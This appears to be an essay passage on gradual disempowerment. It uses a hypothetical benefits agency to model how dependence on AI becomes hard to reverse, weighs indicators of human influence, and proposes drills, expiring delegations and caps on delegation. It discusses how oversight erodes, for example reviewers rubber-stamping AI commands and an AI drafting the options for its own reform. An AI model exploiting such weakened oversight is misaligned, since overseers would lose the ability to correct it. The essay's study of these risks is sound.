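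Suppose deciding a claim by hand costs the agency 100 while its caseworkers are experienced and its forms are easy for people to read. An AI decision costs the supplier's fee plus the average outage damage per claim, and the agency switches to AI once this total falls below 100. A few years later, the remaining caseworkers are out of practice, nobody is training recruits, and the case files have become data that only software can use. A decision by hand now costs 160, so the agency has no financial reason to go back until the cost of AI rises above that. When AI costs between 100 and 160, the agency keeps whichever arrangement it already has.

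If outages do 40 of damage per claim, the agency would return to caseworkers when the fee passed 120. A standby model that cuts the damage to 5 raises this threshold to 155. The AI system decides 95 per cent of claims in both cases, so the agency has not taken on more risk or delegated more decisions, but it would now take a higher fee to make it return to caseworkers.

With the standby model, the agency would also have started delegating at any fee below 95, instead of only below 60. This is the risk compensation in the entrenchment argument. By itself, the standby model raises both thresholds by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 60. The gap grows if managers who no longer fear outages close the manual unit and the cost of a decision by hand rises to 220. The agency would then stay with AI until the fee passed 215. Having several suppliers could also keep the agency using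 AI, because it would respond to a higher fee by switching to another supplier's model before it considered caseworkers.

Human fallbacks have the opposite effect on the gap. If regular practice and readable files keep the cost of a manual decision at 120, the agency would return to caseworkers once the fee reached 115, even if outages caused only 5 in damage.

A minister who wants, on principle, to have people decide claims would also pay less if deciding by hand cost less. With a fee of 60, taking back the 190,000 claims that AI decides each year would cost about 10 million extra a year if a decision by hand cost 120, and about 29 million if it cost 220. She might get funding at the lower figure but not at the higher one.

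Training could delay her longer than the four years estimated earlier if few experienced caseworkers are left to teach recruits. Suppose two experienced caseworkers can train one recruit a year, recruits can train others after a year, and a tenth of the staff leave annually. Staff numbers can then grow by at most 40 per cent a year. Starting from the 320 caseworkers it had in the first year, the agency could reach the 400 it needs for all its claims within a year. Starting from the 20 who remain in the fifth year, it would take about nine years. If those 20 retired first, nobody would be left to teach the recruits. A slow return is not hysteresis in the strict sense, because the agency would recover its staff without any further change in conditions. But few ministers stay in office for nine years, and her successor could cancel the programme before it finished.

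Dornelles and colleagues suggest judging such situations by how reversible they are and how plausible it is that anyone will reverse them. They call a lock-in "hard" when strong social or ecological pressures combine with strong hysteresis or an irreversible change, and "soft" when both are weaker. The agency with a rota is at most softly locked in. It would be close to a hard lock-in if it had no practised staff or readable files and its budget relied on the savings.

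An outage long enough to act like flushing would be a terrible way to end full automation, and the change might not last. If budget cuts and cheap AI pushed the agency back to full automation within a year, the recruits would lose their jobs again, just as the lake turns murky again when the inflow stays at 0.08. A planned reform would have to reduce those pressures as well as rebuild the staff.

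### Politics and foresight

A critic could reasonably say that ecological models of systems without politics, such as lakes, leave out most of what determines whether people can change an institution. In *Collapse and Reorganization in Social-Ecological Systems*, Abel, Cumming and Anderies (2006) tested the adaptive cycle on cases of regional collapse and recovery, and found that they also needed theories of political power to explain what happened. In *The Historical Dynamics of Socio-ecological Traps*, Boonstra and de Boer make the related criticism that research on traps treats history as background rather than as a cause.

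At the benefits agency, this would mean asking who closed the training programme and who gained from the closure. The supplier might have lobbied for it, or a minister might have wanted to weaken the caseworkers' union. An equation that describes "pressure to delegate" as a single number leaves out these choices and makes an arrangement that somebody is defending look like a natural process.

People can also see a threshold coming and stop before it. *Managing the environment and the economy in the presence of hysteresis* models a planner who can reduce pollution while markets determine investment. With hysteresis, the planner almost always avoids catastrophe. This seriously challenges the expectation that societies will stumble into traps. However, real people rarely know where a threshold is, and the people who decide may not be the ones who lose. The agency's managers could foresee every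 step of the caseworkers' decline and still approve it because it balances their budget.

Foresight may also fail when several people share the same system. *The Economics of Shallow Lakes* (Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2003) analyses a shared lake as a game among its users, in which the lake's use as a resource conflicts with its use as a place to put waste. Suppose four farms each add 0.018 units of phosphorus, for a total of 0.072. If one farm adds another 0.002, the total passes the threshold and everyone's water turns murky, but that farm may still gain more from its crops than it loses from the lake. Similarly, if a hundred agencies each saved money by not training caseworkers, expecting to hire from the others, none would find experienced staff when they needed them.

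Political decisions can undo a trap as well as create one. In 2018, the US Congress set up separate funding for severe fire years, so that firefighting would take less of the money meant for thinning and planned burning. This weakened one of the feedbacks that had sustained the old policy without the system having to collapse first, but it didn't remove the fuel that had built up over a century.

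### Who decides what is undesirable

Someone has to judge whether an arrangement is undesirable. Dornelles and colleagues accept this, and to the familiar questions of resilience "of what" and "to what" they add "for whom" and over what period. The period matters at the benefits agency because a future government could want to abolish disability support, and claimants who had wanted reform would then be grateful for the obstacles to changing the system.

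Things are often made hard to change on purpose, and for good reason. Many people want constitutions to be hard to amend because this protects courts and minority rights from temporary majorities. But a constitution normally includes a procedure for amending it if enough people agree for long enough. The agency's dependence on AI has no such procedure. Nobody voted to make the return to caseworkers take nine years, and even a large majority in parliament couldn't shorten it much by passing a law.

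This suggests a narrower test of human influence. An observer could ask whether the arrangement would survive a sustained attempt by the public to change it, rather than whether the AI system's decisions are good. People could still dispute who belongs to the public and how long the attempt must last. Until somebody tries to change the arrangement, the observer also can't tell whether people are unable to change it or are happy with it.

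### Electricity and sewers

Most people depend on electricity, and hardly anyone regrets it. A large city without power would soon lose much of its water supply, heating and transport, and people couldn't replace the grid by keeping up older skills such as candle making. Engineers make the system resilient with spare generators and connections to neighbouring grids, but its users still can't do without it. People depend on sewers in much the same way. If dependence on these systems is hard to reverse and still welcome, hysteresis alone can't be what is wrong with dependence on AI.

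People who object to the electricity system usually object to part of how it runs. Australia's coal industry, which Dornelles and colleagues give as an example of "perverse resilience", has influenced unions and governments and helped to keep climate policy ineffective. Australians can oppose this and still want electricity, and they can replace coal plants with wind farms without interrupting the supply. Depending on electricity doesn't stop them from changing where it comes from, though powerful companies may resist.

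Some uses of AI would be like this. If software at the benefits agency only checked the arithmetic on claims, the staff might forget how to do long division without anybody losing influence. Electricity also left employers needing people. A factory that replaced its steam engine with electric motors still needed workers to run the machines, and they could still strike.

An AI system that decides claims is different in both respects. It applies a contestable rule to people's lives, and it replaces the people who could have refused to apply it. By the tenth year at the agency, it also drafts the options from which ministers choose. Unlike an electricity grid, which has no part in writing the law that regulates it, the AI system has become part of the process through which people would have to reform it. If the minister asks how to reduce the agency's dependence on AI, the system will draft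 the answer, or a standby model will if the system is down.

Dependence could still be acceptable if people kept control over the rules. Suppose parliament can rewrite the disability rules, independent staff can test whether the AI system follows them, and the agency can deploy the new version within a month without interrupting payments. Claimants, much like Australians who want to replace coal, could then seek change without having to switch anything off. But the independent staff would need somewhere to learn enough about disability claims to notice when the system had misread the new law.

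## Using resilience methods to protect human influence

Resilience engineers choose something to protect, decide how far it may fall, and prepare ways to restore it. The benefits agency has so far chosen to protect uptime. Managers could use many of the same methods to protect claimants' influence, but somebody would first have to work out how to measure that influence.

### Indicators for whole societies

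*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes influence as people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. At the agency, claimants would have this influence if they could get the disability rules changed, a refusal overturned or the AI system replaced. Any overall score also depends on a judgement about which of these matters most. A disability campaigner may care mainly about who drafts the rules, which may not matter to a claimant who wins her appeal within a week.

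Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. The weaknesses in the last column are inferences, not part of their proposal.

| Sphere | Proposed indicators | How people could misread or game them |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; AI spending that nobody supervises | A director signs whatever the AI system recommends, and the company reports a human decision |
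| Culture | The share of widely consumed content made mainly by people; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are | Writers don't disclose that AI drafted their work |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security; how well democratic mechanisms affect outcomes | AI drafts short, readable laws that nobody outside the ministry asked for |

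Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these systems have no outside reference point to judge them by. Labour's share of the US economy is an exception because it has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. A fall to 45 per cent would stand out, although AI might not have caused it. Nobody has a comparable record of how many corporate decisions AI makes, so the first few years of data would become the baseline even if people had already lost influence.

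They would also track AI's part in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying, because separate figures for the economy and politics could leave these activities out.

### Indicators for one organisation

Three measures suit a single office better: what share of decisions people make, how often they override the AI system and whether those overrides stand, and how long it takes to establish safe manual control.

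The first is easy to inflate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that programmers approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests to run a command but reject 39 per cent of the whole plans it presents. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't paying attention.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and swap one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published the results to justify making that check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer would at work.

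Suppose the AI system at the benefits agency decides 760 claims each day, and a caseworker has to click to approve each decision. The agency could then report that people make every decision. But if the system wrongly refuses 38 of those claims and tired caseworkers catch 5 per cent of the mistakes, they stop about two wrongful refusals a day.

Override rates are also ambiguous. A low rate may mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers have given up, while a high rate may mean that the system is poor or that managers count a corrected postcode as an override. The agency could learn more by copying the experiment and slipping 100 decisions that it knows to be wrong into the review queue every quarter. It could count how many the caseworkers catch and withdraw the rest before they reach claimants. If the number caught fell from 60 to 30 in a year, that would be strong evidence that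 caseworkers were getting worse at catching errors. But the test would show only whether they notice departures from the rules, not whether they could still object to a rule that the system applied correctly.

A manager can shorten the measured time to safe manual control by announcing the drill in advance, rostering the best crew, or choosing a low standard for "safe". As with the 72-hour test, the figure means little unless somebody outside the organisation sets how much work staff must complete.

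### Recent attempts at measurement

Researchers have started to build such measures, and much depends on what the measures count. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a person's power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals, and combines individual scores into a total that an AI system could try to raise. This definition is more precise than most, but the paper does not examine people's ability to affect one another's power, which is a large part of politics. A minister who can cut thousands of people's support has that ability, as do the voters who can remove her.

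*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes observable signs that institutions are losing capacity, and models the process with an assumed loss of 8 per cent a year. At that rate, an institution's capacity would halve in a little over eight years. The paper also tests rates from 3 to 15 per cent, which would halve capacity in about 23 years and about four years respectively. That range is too wide for a minister to plan recruitment. One study the paper cites in support found that people who relied on AI lost 10 to 15 per cent of a skill each month. Even the lower figure, if it continued, would remove about 72 per cent in a year, so the study is weak support for an annual rate of 8 per cent.

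A forum post, *AI amplified democratic backsliding*, describes an index of how exposed countries' democracies are to AI. It combines 29 indicators specific to AI with 88 of democratic health. The index tracks small early triggers because existing indices capture only threats that have already materialised, by which point the change may be hard to reverse. This reasoning suits gradual disempowerment well, but combining so many indicators dilutes each one. If all 117 counted equally, the complete collapse of one would move the total by less than 1 per cent.

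Companies' usage data are more concrete but shift for reasons unrelated to influence. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together. Automation had been ahead, but by November 2025 augmentation had risen 5 points to 52 per cent and automation had fallen 4 points to 45. Anthropic suggests that new product features may have caused the change, so someone using these data as an indicator of human influence might have mistaken the effect of a software update for a gain in influence.

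The share of work that AI does has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Yet human review of that code had become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Staff who write less than a fifth of the code may still control what goes into the product, provided they review Claude's code more carefully than the testers read their permission requests.

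None of these measures tracks the same institution long enough to show people losing influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that longitudinal studies and forecasting methods might detect disempowerment early, once researchers have defined it more clearly. Before then, the agency could start keeping yearly records of who drafted each rule, who asked for it and whether the minister could have had it drafted without AI.

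### Hollnagel's four abilities

Erik Hollnagel, a founder of resilience engineering, considers four abilities essential to a resilient organisation. It must be able to respond to what happens, measure and monitor what could soon become a threat, learn from experience, and anticipate developments further ahead.

Outage tools, such as standby models, mainly help an organization respond to failures. The monitoring behind them covers little more than speed, errors and downtime. Learning usually begins with an incident, so an agency that has run smoothly for ten years has nothing to investigate. Anticipation gets some attention. European rules require banks to plan for the loss of a technology supplier, but not for the loss of their own loan officers.

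To protect human influence, the agency would have to put more effort into learning and anticipating. It could learn from events that never interrupted a payment. If the minister asked for a gentler disability rule and found that only the AI supplier could draft it, an inquiry could trace how that happened, as engineers do after a near miss. To anticipate problems, the agency might start with its caseworkers' ages. If 12 of its 20 experienced caseworkers will retire within three years, it can calculate now when it will no longer be able to train recruits.

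The ability to respond would still matter, because an indicator that crosses its limit only records a loss of human influence unless somebody can take work back from the AI system.

### Five redesigned tools

Outage tools could help people respond if their designers changed what they protect.

| Tool | What it protects | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular drills with all AI off | Staff's skill and confidence | Slower service on drill days | Who writes the rules |
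| Unannounced interruptions | Knowledge of where the agency depends on AI | Disruption for people who had no warning | Dependence that emerges only after weeks |
| Delegations that expire | Parliament's chance to take decisions back | Legislators' time and spare staff | Delegation that nobody formally approved |
| Decisions reserved for people | Caseworkers' knowledge and freedom to object | A larger wage bill | AI advice that shapes those decisions |
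| Caps on delegation | A minimum amount of human work | Lost savings | Which parts of the work people keep |

**Drills** cause the least delay if an agency starts them before it relies heavily on AI. At the waiting times calculated earlier for a one-day stop, a monthly drill at the benefits agency would cause 960 days of waiting a year if AI normally decides 40 per cent of claims, 3,120 at 55 per cent and 8,880 at 95 per cent. A minister who postpones the first drill until she is worried about dependence will find it much harder to justify.

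**Unannounced interruptions** of every AI model at once, patterned on Google's planned outages of Chubby, would reveal dependence that managers didn't know about. Sherwin (2026), a technologist who teaches at Singularity University, proposes something similar for people, based on the "chaos game day", when engineers set people, teams and machines difficult problems to expose their weaknesses. He compares it to a Dutch custom in which parents leave children in a forest to find their own way back. His essay is opinion and reports no trial of the idea, but it describes a weakness that such an exercise might have exposed. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disrupted Waymo's driverless cars, and traffic came to a standstill.

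**Delegations that expire** would require supporters of an AI system to win a vote to keep it, whereas today its opponents have to win one to end it. Parliament could, for example, let AI decide housing claims for five years, after which the authority would lapse unless parliament renewed it. But if the agency couldn't pay claimants without AI, parliament would have no real choice but to renew. Staggering the expiry dates could prevent this. If a fifth of the AI system's 760 daily claims came up for renewal each year, refusing would mean finding staff for 152 claims, or about 76 caseworkers, instead of 380 for all of them at once. But more renewals could mean less scrutiny of each. Claude Code's users examined plans but approved commands with little scrutiny, and legislators with hundreds of renewals a year might approve those the same way.

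**Reserved decisions** are ones that only a person may make. If the benefits agency reserved all refusals, which are a quarter of its claims, caseworkers would decide 200 a day. This would take 100 caseworkers and cost 5 million a year, at 50,000 each. They would regularly see the people whom the rules harm, and could refuse to apply a cruel rule. But if the AI system picks out the 200 claims, each file comes with an implied recommendation to refuse, which many caseworkers may follow. Parliament could also require that only people draft the options given to the minister. This would need only a handful of experts and might protect more influence than the 100 caseworkers, because one redrafted rule affects every claim.

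**Caps on delegation** would limit an agency's reliance on AI, much as land-use rules limit building on a floodplain. A ministry could pay for an agency's standby model only if the agency kept AI's share of decisions below a ceiling. The agency's own figures show that, up to a share of 40 per cent, stopping the system for a day causes no more waiting than the system's mistakes do, so the ceiling could be set there. A ceiling based on the number of decisions staff can take over is easier to defend than an arbitrary one, and it could rise if the agency trained more people.

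But managers might treat any share below the ceiling as safe. They could also keep to the ceiling while giving AI all the difficult claims, so caseworkers would still decide 60 per cent of claims but never have to use their judgement.

### Cash in Sweden

Sweden is trying to preserve cash alongside digital payments, which work well on most days. The amount of cash in circulation has almost halved since 2008, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Cash-free Sweden backpedals on banknotes*. Do Rzeczy's *Bez gotówki ani rusz. Szwecja zmienia prawo, sklepy muszą przyjmować banknoty* reports that only 71 per cent of retailers accept cash. Of the firms that have stopped, 40 per cent did so in the past five years.

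The government is acting partly because officials worry that cyberattacks, power cuts or war could cause outages. Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration, also warned that digital exclusion was spreading, especially among the elderly. Exclusion would remain a concern even if the payment system never failed.

In 2026, the Swedish parliament voted to make food shops and pharmacies with staffed checkouts accept cash from 1 July, with some exceptions. According to Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*, banks must also give consumers places to deposit cash and help businesses obtain change. Shops can refuse a cash payment if it exceeds about 5,920 kronor, includes more than 25 coins, or would endanger their staff.

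Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, has opened new depots for banknotes and recommends that households keep about 1,000 kronor per adult at home. Its governor, Erik Thedéen, also urged people to use both cash and cards regularly, according to Finextra's *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak*. Regular use serves the same purpose as a rota, since notes kept at home are of little use if shops no longer have change and staff have forgotten how to cash up.

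The law restricts businesses' normal freedom to decide which payments to accept, as the Riksbank explains. It is too early to judge the results, but the first signs are mixed. The day before the law took effect, Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026) reported that a food shop was refusing cash despite it. Dnews' *Η χώρα που τώρα υποχρεώνει σούπερ μάρκετ και φαρμακεία να παίρνουν μετρητά* reports that many businesses still refuse cash and that the law carries no fines, whereas Norway can fine offenders up to 4 per cent of turnover or 25 million kroner. Some of the Swedish businesses refusing cash may be ones the law doesn't cover, such as restaurants.

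Sweden's experience with an older rule is more instructive for designing indicators. Banks must ensure that at least 99.7 per cent of the population lives within 25 kilometres of a place to withdraw cash. They still met this target when Bankomat, the company that runs their cash machines, took over cash transport from a contractor in mid-2025 and ran into serious trouble. Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) says that up to 30 per cent of Bankomat's machines were out of service at times between May and September, and some counties had only one or a few working.

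They could do so largely because the count included ICA supermarkets, which made up almost 41 per cent of withdrawal points in December 2025. Only customers of two banks can withdraw cash there, and only when staff think there is enough in the till. The Post and Telecom Agency calculated that banks could also remove 838 machines from Sweden's three largest cities without missing the target. The Riksbank now proposes that a withdrawal point should count for a bank only if that bank has a contract with whoever runs it.

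The benefits agency could make the same mistake by counting every employee with "caseworker" in their title as part of its human fallback. A better count would include only people who have decided a claim without AI in the past three months and could open the files if the system were down.

Cash gives Swedes some independence from digital payments, and the law gives them a right to use it when they buy food or medicine, but doesn't require them to. Almost half of the respondents to a Riksbank survey thought the decline in cash use was somewhat or very negative, yet it continues. Many of them presumably still pay by card because it is quicker. People can contribute to a trend they regret, which is a reason to protect the option of cash by law instead of leaving it to demand.

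### Celestial navigation in the US Navy

The US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation in the late 1990s and resumed basic lessons in 2015. Sailors using this method find their position with a sextant, an accurate clock and a table of the stars' positions. Even a good reading may be a mile or two out, while satellite navigation is accurate to within metres. The Navy brought the skill back mainly because an enemy could jam or attack the satellite system, so the lessons were preparation for an outage in the strict sense.

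The Navy could revive the skill cheaply because people who knew it were still alive and the method was in books. An agency whose last experienced caseworkers had retired would have neither advantage, since much of what they knew about difficult claims was never written down. The Navy's lessons were also short, and Casner and colleagues' tests of airline pilots suggest that officers would need to keep practising, especially the reasoning.

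*Who's in Charge?* uses navigation by the stars as its example of a skill that people can lose without losing power, and the Navy's decision doesn't contradict this. A satellite receiver shows a captain where the ship is, but the captain's superiors still choose where it goes. Officers who relearn how to navigate by the stars depend less on satellites but gain no say over their orders. Manual practice at the benefits agency would do more to protect human influence, but only because the caseworkers' task includes judgement about how to treat people.

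### The limits of limits

Kulveit and colleagues support some of these measures. Their proposals include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI's autonomy in particular fields, and limits on its ownership of assets. But they warn that such rules often sacrifice value, and that the incentive to get around a rule grows with the value it sacrifices.

Suppose a private insurer must have people make all refusals, which costs it 5 million a year. If the authorities catch one offender in five, a fine of 10 million has an expected cost of 2 million, so the insurer saves money by breaking the rule. The fine would have to exceed 25 million to deter it. If cheaper AI later raises the cost of obeying to 8 million, the fine must exceed 40 million. A fine that parliament sets only once will therefore deter less as AI improves. Sweden's duty to accept cash carries no fine, and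 shops have much less to gain from refusing banknotes than an insurer might from replacing its staff.

International competition adds to the pressure. If some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, Kulveit and colleagues expect that the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. They conclude that limits will "likely serve mostly as stopgaps", though possibly important ones on the way to something more robust. A stopgap could be valuable for the benefits agency, because a cap that held for ten years would leave it with several hundred experienced caseworkers, whom a later parliament could use if it found a better arrangement.

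Some of their other proposals overlap with resilience. They would require AI systems or their outputs to be understandable, so that people can still find their way through law, science and institutions. At the agency, readable files would also make it easier to go back to manual decisions.

Progressive taxes on AI revenue would redistribute money to people and subsidise human work in important sectors, which no resilience method does. For example, a drill can show whether 100 caseworkers are still competent, but it can't raise the 5 million needed to pay them. But the tax would not make the state need its citizens' labour again.

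They also call for faster, more representative and more robust democratic processes, and for AI delegates that could argue for people's interests at the speed of AI-run institutions. Both proposals would affect who sets the agency's goals, whereas resilience methods help the agency meet goals that somebody else has set. A delegate could help thousands of refused claimants find one another and propose a new rule, although their influence would then depend on AI too.

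Kulveit and colleagues think more direct democracy might not solve the problem, because it could leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture. A referendum would give every claimant a vote on the disability rules. But if AI-written campaigns had already persuaded most other voters that claimants were frauds, voters might choose harsher rules than the minister's.
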